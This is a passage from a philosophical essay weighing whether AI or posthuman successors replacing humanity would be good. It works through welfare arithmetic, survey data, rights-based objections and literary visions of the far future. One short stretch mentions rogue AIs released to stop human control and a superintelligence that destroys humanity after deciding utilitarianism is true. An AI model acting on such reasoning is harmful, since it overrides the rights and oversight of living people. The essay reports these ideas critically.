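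This principle, combined with strict impartiality, may imply a duty of self-extinction. Rueda imagines that each posthuman life contains twice the average welfare of a human one. A posthuman population only slightly more than half the size of ours would then contain more total welfare, and if it makes no difference who enjoys that welfare, humans should let posthumans replace them. He describes this as collective self-sacrifice, which the principle would make a duty rather than an admirable but optional act.

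Rueda sets out this reasoning in order to reject it. One of Rueda's three concerns is the harm the transition would cause. Large parts of humanity would refuse to take part, so two populations would probably live side by side, with new hierarchies and perhaps violence between them, rather than one smoothly replacing the other.

Another concern is fairness between generations. People alive before the posthumans arrived would pay for a programme that benefited others. That money could not be spent on reducing poverty or tackling climate change, and laboratory animals would suffer in the research. An asteroid or a nuclear war might also end the programme halfway, after many generations had paid for it.

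Rueda's remaining concern, which he calls the alignment problem, is that we don't know what posthumans would value. We might engineer beings for a kind of happiness that they turned out not to care about. They might even be dissatisfied with their own well-being and seek their own extinction in favour of a "post-posthuman" species. The principle would give them no reason to stop, and Shiller's argument would likewise apply to his artificial creatures once someone designed better ones.

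Rueda concludes that self-extinction is not a duty and that a full programme of posthuman evolution is ethically flawed. His first two concerns are practical and would shrink if the change were cheap, safe and popular. Doubt about what posthumans would value is more serious, because it affects whether we can know that their world would be better. This doubt is less damaging to Shiller's argument than to the genetic programme, though that depends on his large assumption that we can choose the psychology of what we build.

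### Two futures in numbers

A simple example shows how much depends on the way we add up welfare. Suppose humanity could last another 10,000 centuries, with 10 billion lives in each and an average welfare of 50 units per life. That makes 10¹⁴ lives and a total of 5 × 10¹⁵ units. A successor civilisation would have the same number of lives at an average welfare of 60, for a total of 6 × 10¹⁵. Each of the 10 billion people now alive would lose 30 units in the changeover, or 3 × 10¹¹ altogether.

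Under the total view, the better outcome is the one with more total well-being, whoever has it. Under the average view, it is the one with more well-being per life. Under the person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist whichever outcome occurs. In this example, that includes only people now alive, because later humans exist in one future and successors in the other.

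| View | Human future | Successor future, less the cost of the changeover | Which is better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 5.9997 × 10¹⁵ | Successor future |
| Average | 50 | 59.997 | Successor future |
| Person-affecting | Living people lose nothing | 10 billion living people lose 30 units each | Human future |

The harm to living people is 0.03 per cent of the gain, but each of them loses three-fifths of the good in an ordinary human life. The total view would favour the successors even if their lives were only a hundredth of a unit better than ours.

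It would also favour them if the machines began by killing everybody. Even if each victim lost a whole lifetime's welfare, the loss would be 5 × 10¹¹ units, or 0.05 per cent of the gain. The gain would outweigh a loss of up to 100,000 units for each living person, the welfare of 2,000 human lives.

This is why critics say that the total view makes the harm to living people count for almost nothing. Torres objects that utilitarians treat persons as interchangeable containers of value, so the trillions not yet born far outweigh the eight billion who would die. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019) argues that comparing two populations leaves out how one gets from the first to the second, which may involve "a dying out or even a genocide".

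A defender of the total view can answer that the total in the example includes all of the harm to living people. The harm is outweighed because the future is long, and if the future lasted only a few years, the harm would decide the matter. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the total view ignores the living. But it doesn't answer the objection that gains to others, however many there are, don't make up for a large loss to one person.

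Shiller's principle is more cautious than the total view. He requires our loss to be "comparatively low" and explains that humans must be able to die out in relative comfort. A loss of 30 units out of 50 is low compared with the gain but hardly comfortable. His principle would permit almost any sacrifice if "comparatively low" means low relative to the benefit, but the changeover in the example fails his test if it means low relative to what people have to lose.

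The comparison also depends on how certain the outcome is. If there were more than a one-in-six chance that the successors' lives would contain no welfare at all, for instance because they were not conscious, the human future would have the higher expected total. Waiting a century, by contrast, would lose only 10¹¹ units, or 0.01 per cent of the gain. If research during that century lowered the chance of failure by even one in 10,000, the expected gain would be about six times the loss, so someone who accepts the total view has good reason not to hurry.

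### When the numbers change

The average view agrees with the total view in the table only because the two populations are the same size. If there were a hundred times as many successors, each with a welfare of 1, their total welfare would be twice the human total, but their average would be a fiftieth of the human average.

The AI researcher Hendrycks (2026) gives a version of this case in *Eigenism*, comparing a billion humans who lead joyful lives with a hundred trillion AIs whose lives are barely worth living. There are 100,000 times as many AIs as humans, so the AIs' total welfare is larger as long as each has more than a hundred-thousandth of a human's welfare. The total view implies that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population whose members have lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this general result the Repugnant Conclusion.

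Hendrycks proposes multiplying each being's well-being by its connectedness to us, which is roughly how much it shares of our particular history, relationships and projects. If all future humans had one degree of connectedness and all successors had another, the human future in the main example would rank higher whenever the successors' degree was less than five-sixths of the humans'. Hendrycks also divides the credit for a shared trait among everyone who has it, so a trillion copies of one contented mind count for no more than a few. When everyone in a world shares a trait, this amounts to averaging their well-being.

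The proposal blocks replacement by vast numbers of strangers. But its formula assumes that closeness to us makes a life count for more, and someone who holds the total view will ask why it should. The proposal also gives little protection to humans a million years from now, because Hendrycks expects connectedness to fade over time, and successors brought up on human culture might be closer to us than those future humans would be.

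The person-affecting view protects only the people already here, so it may be a weaker defence of humanity than it looks. If the changeover left them no better or worse off, neither the human future nor the successor future would be worse than the other. If it gave each of them one extra unit of wellbeing, say through better medical care from the machines, the successor future would be better for them. So would a future in which the same pleasant century was followed by an empty world. The philosopher Jan Narveson accepted something like this. As Torres explains, he held that we have no obligation to keep the species going, since people who choose not to have children do nothing bad.

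In its simple form, the view also has trouble with Shiller's climate example, and it gives us no reason to mind if the successors are miserable, because their existence depends on our choice. Most people would want to avoid both results, which requires giving some weight to such beings. They then need to explain why the successors' misery should matter to us but their happiness should not.

### How three families of view judge a painless replacement

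Torres sorts views about human extinction into three families. All of them hold that it would be bad for the last humans to suffer or to die early against their will. They differ on whether it also matters that no humans would be left. On an equivalence view, this adds nothing to the badness of those harms. On a further-loss view it makes extinction much worse, and on a pro-extinctionist view it is an improvement. Torres developed the scheme for human extinction in general, but it is also useful for classifying views about replacement.

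An equivalence theorist would find nothing bad in human extinction if people freely decided to leave the world to machines and had no children. That would make replacement unobjectionable, but not necessarily good. Even a painless extinction could be very bad if it were not chosen. If a machine killed everyone instantly and without warning, that would be very bad unless Epicurus was right that death harms nobody.

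Equivalence theorists also have reason to doubt that the end would be comfortable. Torres argues that extinction may cause a kind of suffering that other disasters do not. People in trouble console each other by saying it isn't the end of the world, but the last generations couldn't say that. In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), the sole survivor is crushed by loneliness. David Benatar, who thinks extinction desirable, concedes that the final generation might be so badly off that it could be right to create some extra people to soften the decline. Shiller's answer, that the last humans would have artificial companions, may ease the loneliness but does less for people who despair because humanity is ending.

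Further-loss theorists disagree about what would be lost. Lost happiness is the easiest loss for successors to make good. If the loss is unfinished business, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe, a cleverer species might finish it sooner. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that morality has a place in the physical world because of humans, the only creatures we know of who can take responsibility for what they do. Successors would preserve that place only if they were moral agents too. Other theorists care about the memory of the dead, which would survive if the successors kept it. Some transhumanists would regret the loss of a posthuman future, but replacement by successors would not cause that loss.

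Pro-extinctionists instead disagree about the successors. Benatar holds that coming into existence is always a harm, because the absence of pain is good while the absence of pleasure is not bad if nobody is deprived of it. His argument isn't specific to humans, so a successor who ever felt pain would also be harmed by being created, even with a welfare of 60. An environmentalist who wants humans gone for the sake of forests and whales would want to know how much land the machines would use. Only those who want humans to make room for something better would welcome the replacement for the successors' own sake.

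Painless replacement can therefore be a matter of indifference, a great gain or a repeat of the original mistake. Two people who agree that extinction would not be so bad may disagree completely about whether anything should come after us.

### Testing Parfit's comparison

Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. He predicted that most people would disagree with him and think the difference between the first two outcomes was greater than the difference between the last two. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked members of the public to make a version of this comparison.

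They changed his wording slightly. They replaced "peace", which has pleasant associations of its own, with "no catastrophe", and nuclear war with "a catastrophe". The lesser catastrophe killed 80 per cent of people, not 99, to make it more believable that humanity would recover. Participants ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who put no catastrophe first and total extinction last then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying, or between 80 and 100 per cent dying. The researchers counted people who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

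In their main study they divided 1,251 British participants among five conditions:

- **Control:** the three outcomes with no further comment.
- **Animals:** the catastrophe struck zebras instead of humans.
- **Sterilisation:** the catastrophe left people unable to have children but killed nobody.
- **Salience:** the text reminded participants that survivors of a partial catastrophe could go on to a long future.
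- **Utopia:** humanity, if it survived, would live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression.

They repeated all five conditions with 855 Americans, and the control and utopia conditions with 196 Oxford students and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk their most important cause. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

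| Condition | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Animals | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Salience | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit's prediction was right. Fewer than a quarter of the public judged the step to extinction to be the greater difference, even though the change from 99 to 80 per cent meant that this step killed a fifth of humanity instead of a hundredth.

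Schubert and colleagues think that people focus on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The animal and sterilisation results support the first half of this explanation, although the effect of sterilisation was not statistically significant among Americans. The salience results support the second half. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This may mean that reflection leads people towards Parfit's view, but it doesn't show that his view is correct. The last column covers only 65 people, who were in the study because they were concerned about extinction.

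In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) used three surveys to ask whether extinction within the next hundred years would be good or bad, a simpler question than Parfit's comparison. In 2022, 69 per cent of 185 Americans said it would be bad, as did 70 per cent of 143 Chinese participants in 2023 and 66 per cent of 251 Americans in 2024. Schubert and colleagues had found 78 per cent in a sample of 183 Americans. Between 7 and 9 per cent of participants in the later surveys thought extinction would be good, and the rest thought it neither good nor bad. On average, people considered it bad even if nobody suffered, which is some evidence against the idea that the public are all equivalence theorists. The reasons they endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations.

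None of these studies mentioned successors. The utopia condition comes closest to the question of replacement, because participants minded extinction much more when it prevented a wonderful future. But that future was for humans, so we can't tell from their answers whether they cared about the happiness itself, which machines might have in our place, or about humans enjoying it. Adding a condition in which everyone dies and happy machines inherit the Earth would help to separate the two.

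### From "better" to "ought"

Even if the successor future would be better, it doesn't follow that anyone may bring it about. A surgeon who killed one patient for organs to save five others would produce a better outcome by most measures, but almost everyone thinks the surgeon must not do it. The patient has a right to live, and the good of the others doesn't override that right. If rights work like this, the living can refuse to be killed, dispossessed or sterilised for the successors' benefit, however large that benefit is.

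The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism leads to a similar conclusion without adding up welfare. It holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and each person objects to principles on their own behalf. Finneron-Burns, whom Torres quotes, concludes that extinction would not be wrong if it had "no involuntary negative impacts on current people's interests". But living people would have grounds to object to any serious loss imposed on them. In the two-futures example, 10 billion people could each object to losing 30 units. The successors could not object to being left uncreated, because they would not exist to do so. A contractualist might grant merely possible beings a claim to exist. The successors could then object too, but so could the humans who would never be born if machines took their place.

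These objections apply to an imposed replacement but have little force against a couple who decide to have no children and leave their savings to a foundation that builds happy machines. Reproductive freedom includes the freedom not to reproduce, and if everyone chose not to, this would violate nobody's rights. Shiller has such a future in mind, so accusing him of advocating murder misses the point.

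There is little sign that people would agree to be replaced, so defenders of replacement can't assume consent. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, found that in 2023, 69 per cent of American adults supported a ban on sentient AI and 63 per cent a ban on AI smarter than humans. People who want such machines banned are unlikely to want them to replace humans. Opinions may have changed since, and people might answer differently if they knew the machines would be happy and friendly.

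Humans could also be replaced without agreeing to it or being obviously coerced. Hendrycks points out that replacement need not involve open violence, because people may stand by while economic forces erode human influence. He also worries that if humans did resist, utilitarians who believe AIs have moral standing might release rogue AIs to stop humanity from keeping control of the future.

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) considers a possibility raised in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, that hedonistic utilitarianism, on which only pleasure and suffering matter, is the true morality. If it were, a superintelligent machine that was bound to discover this and act on it would destroy us. If the machine instead kept whatever values its makers gave it, there would be a "momentous dilemma" between what is best for humanity and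 what is best for the universe, and a small group might face that choice alone.

Even a designer who was convinced that replacement would be best should hesitate to impose it, because nobody could undo it. Rueda's doubts about what posthumans would value also apply to the designer's judgment as much as to anyone's. A designer who is willing to make way for machines can make that choice only for himself or herself, not for other people who have not agreed to give up their future.

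A vote would not fully solve the problem. Suppose that 99 per cent of the 10 billion people alive chose to be the last of their line, and that the other 100 million wanted children. If the majority left them alone, the result would be coexistence rather than replacement. On the figures used earlier, keeping a steady population of 100 million humans for 10,000 centuries would lose 10¹³ units, or 1 per cent of the gain from complete replacement. Anyone who gives rights priority over totals will think this loss small enough to accept for the sake of leaving people in peace. On the total view, though, it is a strong reason to stop the 100 million from having children, because it is more than thirty times the whole harm of the changeover.

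## What would make a posthuman future grand

The total well-being in a posthuman future explains only part of its appeal. Someone who has never heard of the total view can still be stirred by the thought of minds spreading among the stars for billions of years. Calling such a future grand is an aesthetic judgment about how impressive it is to contemplate, and that kind of judgment can be right even about something morally terrible. Visitors are right to find the Colosseum grand, for example, even though the Romans built it so that crowds could watch people and animals die.

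Grandeur has five parts: scale, duration, achievement, variety and the shape of the story, meaning how a civilisation's history builds, turns and ends. Achievement depends on how difficult and worthwhile the civilisation's accomplishments are, and variety on the range of its lives, minds and cultures. Some of these parts can be present without the others. Bacteria have lived in enormous numbers for more than three billion years but have no achievements. The Apollo programme lasted little more than a decade, but its short duration hardly lessens the achievement of putting people on the Moon.

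### Sandberg's grand futures

Anders Sandberg, a transhumanist who trained in computational neuroscience and worked for years at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has tried to quantify how grand the future could be. By 2023 the draft of his book *Grand Futures* ran to 1,400 pages. In *Anders Sandberg on Exploratory Engineering, Value Diversity, and Grand Futures* (2023), an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, he explains his method, exploratory engineering, which means working out what someone could build under the known laws of physics if money were no object. The British Interplanetary Society did this in the late 1930s for a Moon landing using solid-fuel rockets. The mission that eventually flew was very different, but the society had good reason to think a Moon landing was possible.

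Sandberg's blog post *What kinds of grand futures are there?* gives the main results. The population figures are lower bounds on what physics seems to allow, and the lifetimes are rough estimates.

| How far the civilisation spreads | Possible population | Possible lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Earth only | No figure given | About a billion years, while the biosphere lasts |
| The solar system | 10 trillion | About 5 billion years |
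| The Milky Way | 10²⁹ | Trillions of years on starlight |
| Other galaxies | 10³⁸ | Trillions of years on starlight |

A civilisation with artificial sources of energy might outlive the stars and continue until protons decay, if they ever do, more than 10³² years from now. It could surround stars with Dyson spheres, structures that capture a star's entire energy output and offer millions of times the Earth's living space. It could also move objects as large as galaxies. Sandberg does not expect faster-than-light travel or infinite resources. The expansion of the universe will put remote galaxies out of reach of anyone who has not set out for them within about 100 billion years.

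These figures measure scale, duration and engineering achievement, but not what anyone would do with the time and space. Sandberg admits that he ended up with a "grandiose future with nobody around", because he describes the limits on a civilisation rather than, say, an ordinary day in the life of a posthuman Mrs Brown.

His post also lists futures that would be really good, most of them much less exotic than the engineering. In what he calls modest futures, humanity survives for as long as is appropriate without doing anything very strange, and people have idyllic lives and perhaps near-perfect justice. In others, humanity tends the Earth's biosphere, abolishes suffering or survives as long as it can. Still others involve extreme happiness, thought far beyond our own, creative play with the universe, and deliberate change into posthuman forms. These futures can be combined. Sandberg imagines,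 for example, a moral trade in which people who want to stay at home keep an idyllic Earth while the expansionists take the rest.

So the future can be grand in Sandberg's sense without humans disappearing, and a posthuman civilisation does not have to take up much space. He told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that all of humanity could live as software on computers powered by solar panels on part of the Sahara.

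Sandberg does not claim to know which of these futures would be best. He writes, "I don't know what goals are right," and told 80,000 Hours that his book does not discuss what "good" and "grand" mean until relatively late. This is reasonable in a study of physical limits, but it means nobody can cite those limits as evidence that a future near them would be better than a modest one.

Awe is also a poor measure of large numbers. Sandberg points out that if he told an audience that the future would hold 10¹⁰⁰ people and then corrected this to 10⁹⁰, most of them would shrug. The correction divides the population by ten billion, which is proportionally a larger cut than going from everyone now alive to a single person. He suggests that we may be unable to grasp such numbers, or that extra people may add less value once there are a great many, as a second golden pyramid adds little to the first.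 Either way, our awe at 10³⁸ people is almost no help in judging how much better they would make the future than 10²⁹ would.

### The coral reef

For Sandberg, the most important part of grandeur is variety. He told the journalist Lydia Laurenson, in *The Mega-Diverse Coral Reef Future of Humanity* (2020), that he wants a future like a coral reef, with many posthuman offshoots, some as big as whales and others as small as worms, that compete and form strange partnerships. He dreads a future that gets stuck in one state forever. On Hear This Idea, he asked whether anyone would want a trillion little Cotswold villages, all drinking tea and watching the cricket. Each would be a good place to live, but he thinks adding more would eventually stop making the universe better.

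Sandberg believes that diversity is good in itself, even in an ecosystem that nobody ever sees, but he concedes that we have no good measure of it and no good theory of complexity. His best argument for it is that new kinds of value may keep emerging. The early universe was hot plasma. Life came later, then creatures that could feel, and eventually creatures that cared about justice, and each step may have brought a new kind of value. Sandberg sees no reason for this to stop with us. There may be greater kinds of value that we can't imagine, just as primordial slime could not have imagined anything more valuable than photosynthesis.

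This is a good reason to keep many kinds of mind going while we don't yet know every kind of value, but it does not show that variety is good in itself. A civilisation that had already found every kind of value could stop experimenting and fill the universe with the best one. New kinds of mind could also bring new kinds of misery, as the first animals to feel pain did.

Sandberg accepts that his reef would contain moray eels. He doubts that we can ever get rid of all suffering and thinks the variety would be worth it. But the eels' prey would suffer for that variety and get little of the benefit, so his claim needs a moral argument as well as an aesthetic one, even if a visitor to the reef might agree with him.

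### Haldane's Venus

The modern taste for futures on this scale is about a century old. "The Last Judgment", the final essay in the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's *Possible Worlds and Other Essays* (1927), is a history of the end of the Earth, broadcast to infants on Venus some forty million years from now.

Haldane's Earth-dwellers live for three thousand years. They have almost abolished pain, they devote themselves to love, art and music, and they breed beautiful flowers but decline to change themselves. They take their power from the tides, which slows the Earth's rotation and eventually brings the Moon closer. They have millions of years of warning but do nothing effective about it, because most of them care less about the death of their species than about their own deaths. The Moon breaks up, and the fragments bury the tropics and boil the sea.

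A few hundred thousand people have chosen otherwise. They resolve that "though men died, man should live for ever", and breed their descendants to endure the heat and thin oxygen of Venus. Only 11 of their 1,734 large projectiles land safely. The settlers exterminate the native life with synthetic bacteria. Their descendants acquire a sense that keeps each of them, awake or asleep, under the influence of the community's voice, and they lose pity, which their historian describes as an unpleasant feeling caused by the suffering of others. The last crew to arrive can no longer have children with the Venusians, who therefore use them for experiments. The Venusians plan to settle Jupiter next, with a dwarf race bred for its gravity, and hope one day to control all the usable matter in the galaxy.

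The Venusian historian does not much regret the loss of the Earth, because "happiness does not summate". On this view, which rejects the total view, ten million happy people are not a million times better than ten, but the cooperation of ten million is something no individual could achieve. Yet the historian also thinks the destruction of the Earth will be negligible if the heirs of humanity win the galaxy, and that judgment relies on adding things up. Anyone who holds both positions needs to explain why more planets would make the world better if more happiness does not.

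In an epilogue, Haldane calls the Venusians' society a "monstrous ant-heap" and puts his own ideal somewhere between the two worlds. Yet he deliberately makes their project magnificent. He thinks that our aims are too small for the time and space that science has revealed, and that imagining a larger plan is a valuable spiritual exercise. He ends by saying that humanity must either prove that its destiny is in eternity and infinity, beside which the individual counts for almost nothing, or perish with all its works. The Venusians have scale, duration and achievement, but they have given up most of what would make a reader want to be one of them.

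### Stapledon's Last Men

*Last and First Men* (1930), by the novelist and philosopher Olaf Stapledon, follows eighteen human species over about two billion years. Ours is the first, and it destroys itself. Stapledon hoped this would not happen, and wrote in the preface that he imagined it "for aesthetic purposes". He called the book an attempt at myth, meaning a story that expresses the highest admirations of its culture. He thought an adequate myth had to allow for the tragedy of a whole race.

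In the final chapter, *The Last of Man*, the eighteenth species lives on Neptune and has recently learned that radiation from a diseased star will cause the sun to destroy them within thirty thousand years. They had expected to fill the galaxy. After some inner turmoil, they come to see human history as "a completed work of art", which they admire as much for its sudden end as for its unfulfilled promise. They also begin scattering artificial seeds of life among the stars, although they find the work repugnant and it has only a tiny chance of success.

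Haldane's Venusians look for grandeur in what they have yet to conquer. Stapledon's Last Men find it in a completed story, so an early end improves the story's shape even though it cuts the story short.

Twenty thousand years later in Stapledon's story, radiation has damaged the Last Men's brains. They have become cruel and suspicious of one another, and they can no longer recover the vision that once reconciled them to their fate. They now find it hideous that humanity should be "roasted alive like a trapped mouse". In the book's closing speech, the youngest of them replies that he does not know whether the universe is beautiful or whether human agony adds to its beauty, but he is sure that humanity itself has been a kind of music, and that it is very good to have been human.

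The speech is moving partly because it claims so little. The young man doesn't say that the beauty of the story justifies the burning, and nothing in the chapter suggests it does. The Last Men could admire their doom while it was far away and their minds were still sound. People living through a tragedy are badly placed to enjoy its shape, and readers who find the ending magnificent aren't living through it.

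### Lewis's funeral oration

The writer and Christian apologist C. S. Lewis admired these stories and thought them dangerous. In *The Funeral of a Great Myth (of Popular Evolution)*, Lewis (1967) eulogizes a picture of the universe he grew up believing. In this picture, life begins by an extremely unlikely chance, survives against the odds, and produces a shivering, naked biped who learns to master nature. His descendants become demigods who rule the planet or the galaxy. In the best versions, the suns then go out and everything ends in nothing. Lewis says a version that stopped with the demigods on their throne would lack "the highest grandeur".

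Lewis accepts the biological theory of evolution as a scientific hypothesis, but argues that the myth turns a theory about change into a story about improvement. He cites Haldane himself, who wrote that for every case of progress in evolution there are ten of degeneration. Lewis also argues that the myth is older than the science. In Keats's *Hyperion*, published nearly forty years before Darwin's *The Origin of Species*, one of the old gods accepts that they must give way to more beautiful successors, because "on our heels a fresh perfection treads". Since people wanted such a story before the science existed, Lewis concludes that the science did not produce it.

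Lewis's main objection is that the myth undermines itself. It relies on scientific reasoning but also makes reason the accidental product of a mindless process, which Lewis thinks would leave us no grounds for trusting reason. This is the weakest part of the essay. A mindless process could favour creatures whose beliefs about predators and food were mostly true, and so could produce minds that reason fairly well. The objection also does not apply to the transhumanists considered here. Sandberg thinks people could choose to build a grand future and could fail, not that the cosmos is bound to improve.

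Lewis's point about imagination is harder to answer. He felt the myth's "almost perfect grandeur" all his life and wrote that it appealed to every part of him except his reason. If people already longed for a story in which something finer replaces them, their excitement about it is no evidence that acting it out would be good.

### Weston on Mars

Lewis had already made the moral case in fiction. In *Out of the Silent Planet* (Lewis 1938), the physicist Weston travels to Mars to claim it for humanity and must defend himself before the angelic being who rules the planet. He declares that the claims of Life outrank those of morality, and that humans may displace lesser creatures on one world after another until their descendants live wherever life is possible. The hero, Ransom, translates the speech into the Martians' simpler language. Much of it sounds absurd in plain words, and he cannot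 translate some of it.

The ruler then asks Weston what he loves and concludes that it is only the seed of his race. Weston does not love the human body, because he admits that his descendants may have any shape, or the human mind, because they may think in ways we cannot guess. He does not love his fellow humans either, since he was ready to sacrifice Ransom.

This is a good question for anyone who would count every possible descendant as "humanity". Bostrom would answer that he cares about well-being, knowledge and other things that any kind of mind could have. That answer is better than Weston's, but it makes ancestry irrelevant, so someone who gives it has no reason to prefer that our descendants fill the galaxy rather than equally good strangers.

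Lewis told the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke that a view similar to Weston's was coming, and cited Haldane's *Possible Worlds* and Stapledon as signs of it, according to A Pilgrim in Narnia's *A Sarcasta-Review of the Ransom Trilogy by J.B.S. Haldane* (2015). Haldane replied in *Auld Hornie, F.R.S* (1946), a review of Lewis's trilogy. He praises the storytelling, mocks the science, and says that his main quarrel with Lewis is "for his attack on my species". He complains that Lewis credits human virtue to God and human evil to the Devil. Haldane thinks that people can be extremely good or bad without supernatural help, that each generation creates greater possibilities of both, and that humanity can rise by its own efforts. He would be happy if every human baby had as good a chance of growing up as the mosquito larvae in his laboratory.

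This is a strong defence of trying to improve human life, but it does not defend the Venusians, because saving babies is a project for people who feel pity. Lewis drafted a reply. According to Lewisiana's *A Scientist Strikes Back*, it was published in 1966, after both men had died, and its last page or two is missing. In it he describes his target as the belief that the survival of our species is the supreme moral end, even if the species must lose its pity, happiness and freedom to survive. Haldane's Venusians have given up all three. In 1951 Haldane admitted that he had repeatedly contradicted himself and that he now thought some of his earlier statements were false, though he didn't say which.

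### Unfinished business

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett wanted humanity to continue because he saw its history as an exciting adventure with long-term endeavours that are not yet complete. This more modest case for continuing the human story does not depend on expanding to other galaxies. Nor does it depend on the happiness of possible people, which Bennett did not believe gives us a reason to create them. He regarded his wish for humanity to continue as a personal preference. In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) tries to turn it into a reason that others could share.

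Knutzen starts by distinguishing projects that have a goal from those that do not. Science has one, the systematic understanding of nature, so people can make progress towards it and perhaps finish. Art does not seem to have one, and Picasso is supposed to have said after seeing the Lascaux cave paintings that we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. We can hope that people will go on making art, but it makes no sense to hope that they will complete it. Knutzen calls the value of carrying on "perpetuation-value" and the value of getting closer to a worthwhile goal "progress-value". Extinction would be bad partly because it would cut off progress-value.

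The goals must also make it worth having a future at all. If there are going to be people, they should not go hungry, but preventing hunger is not a reason for there to be people. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be a reason.

Knutzen argues that this value is separate from well-being. Even if future people would be equally well off whether or not they found a unified theory of physics, it would still seem more meaningful for them to find it. Similarly, if the average person were equally well off in both, a long future with little cultural development would contain more total well-being than a shorter one in which humanity reaches its full cultural potential, but someone could reasonably prefer the shorter one.

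Knutzen considers the objection that a pattern of progress spread over centuries might be pointless if it made no one better off. The objection compares it to a chain of lights that people form across the Earth, which makes a beautiful pattern from space but is pointless because nobody is there to see it and nobody enjoys taking part. Knutzen replies that science, unlike the lights, aims at something worth having and gives meaning to the lives of those who take part. This seems right as far as it goes, but it is most convincing where scientists care about what they are doing, and it leaves open how much a discovery would matter if no one could appreciate it.

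### Could successors finish it?

Knutzen compares science to a relay race that lasts for many lifetimes. Only one runner crosses the finish line, but the whole team wins, including members who died long before. The value does not depend on which person carries the baton. Knutzen has human runners in mind, so the comparison leaves open whether a posthuman or a machine could join the team.

Suppose humans taught their successors physics, gave them the archives and the open problems, and died out peacefully, and the successors completed the theory because they cared about the answer. It would be natural to say that they had finished what Galileo and Newton helped to begin. If the successors had instead killed everyone and then found our libraries useful, they would have the same theory but would not have finished our project, just as a runner who knocks down the last member of a relay team and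 carries the baton over the line has not won the race for that team. A species in another galaxy that worked out the theory without ever hearing of us would have completed its own project and left ours unfinished.

These cases suggest that a willing handover matters more than shared biology. Knutzen allows that human minds may be too limited to understand nature fully, in which case unenhanced humans could never complete the project without successors. For someone who cares about progress-value, this is an argument for creating posthumans, but not for a future without humans, who could still be there when the project is completed.

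Unfinished projects can also run out. Knutzen accepts that if every valuable goal-directed project were complete, extinction would no longer be bad in this way. A very clever successor might finish physics in a century, and progress-value would then give no reason to want the next trillion years unless new projects had arisen. Arguments from unfinished projects therefore fit badly with arguments from duration, although speeches about our cosmic destiny often combine them.

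### Cosmic significance

Some people want a posthuman future because they feel that humans are too small to matter in so large a universe. The philosopher Guy Kahane's *Our Cosmic Insignificance* (2014) argues that a thing's significance depends on how its value compares with the other value around it. Empty space and dead rock have no value, so no amount of them can make us insignificant. If we are the only intelligent life in the universe, we may have most of its value and be immensely significant, but we are much less significant if the universe is crowded with civilisations like ours.

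On this account, we would not need to settle galaxies to matter. A single happy town, alone in an otherwise lifeless universe, would have all the value in it. So would a civilisation of 10³⁸ posthumans that was just as alone, though it might contain far more value in total.

If our successors lived alongside us in much greater numbers and had much better lives, humans would be less significant, because we would have only a tiny share of the total value. If we then disappeared, they would have nearly all of it. Final extinction, with no successors, might instead leave a universe with little or nothing of value. Kahane's account therefore gives us much more reason to worry about an empty world than about being replaced.

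It also does not guarantee that what is significant is good. If a race of torturers were alone in the universe, their actions would matter more than anything else.

### Three civilisations

Comparing three imaginary futures shows how much a future's grandeur can differ from its goodness. Welfare is measured in the same units as in the earlier example, where an ordinary human life contained 50.

The Empire has 10²⁹ members spread across the Milky Way. A tenth are rulers, all of one type, with a welfare of 80. The rest are slaves, also all of one type, with a welfare of minus 20, which means their lives are worse than not existing. The Empire began with a few thousand refugees, conquered the galaxy, completed physics and rearranged the stars. It will die trillions of years from now, when the last star burns out.

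The Towns are home to ten million humans, who live on Earth for a million years with an average welfare of 60. They are kind to one another, play music and grow vegetables, and their history has few events.

The Reef has ten trillion posthumans of many thousands of kinds, living around the solar system for five billion years. Their average welfare is 40, because some kinds prey on others. They have done remarkable things, though in no particular direction.

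| | Empire | Towns | Reef |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Duration | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Achievement | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Variety | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Shape of the story | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Goodness on the total view | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Goodness on the average view | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

Some of these rankings are debatable. For example, a reader who dislikes epics may prefer the story of the Towns. But the Empire ranks first on four of the five parts of grandeur and last on both measures of goodness, with an average welfare of minus 10 and a total at any one time of minus 10³⁰.

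Changing one feature of the Empire at a time makes the separation between grandeur and value clearer. If the Empire shrank to a single planet, it would be much less grand, but also much less bad because it would have fewer slaves. A larger or longer-lasting civilisation has more of whatever is good or bad in it. If the rulers freed the slaves and everyone came to have a welfare of 50, the Empire would keep its size, lifespan and discoveries, but on the total view it would go from the worst of the three futures to by far the best.

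People sometimes call a thing "grand" only if it is also good. They might object that a civilisation built on slavery cannot be truly grand, because its cruelty spoils its achievements. If the word is used this way, the grandeur of a posthuman future cannot be a reason for thinking it good, because we would have to establish that the future was good before we could call it grand.

### Does grandeur give a moral reason?

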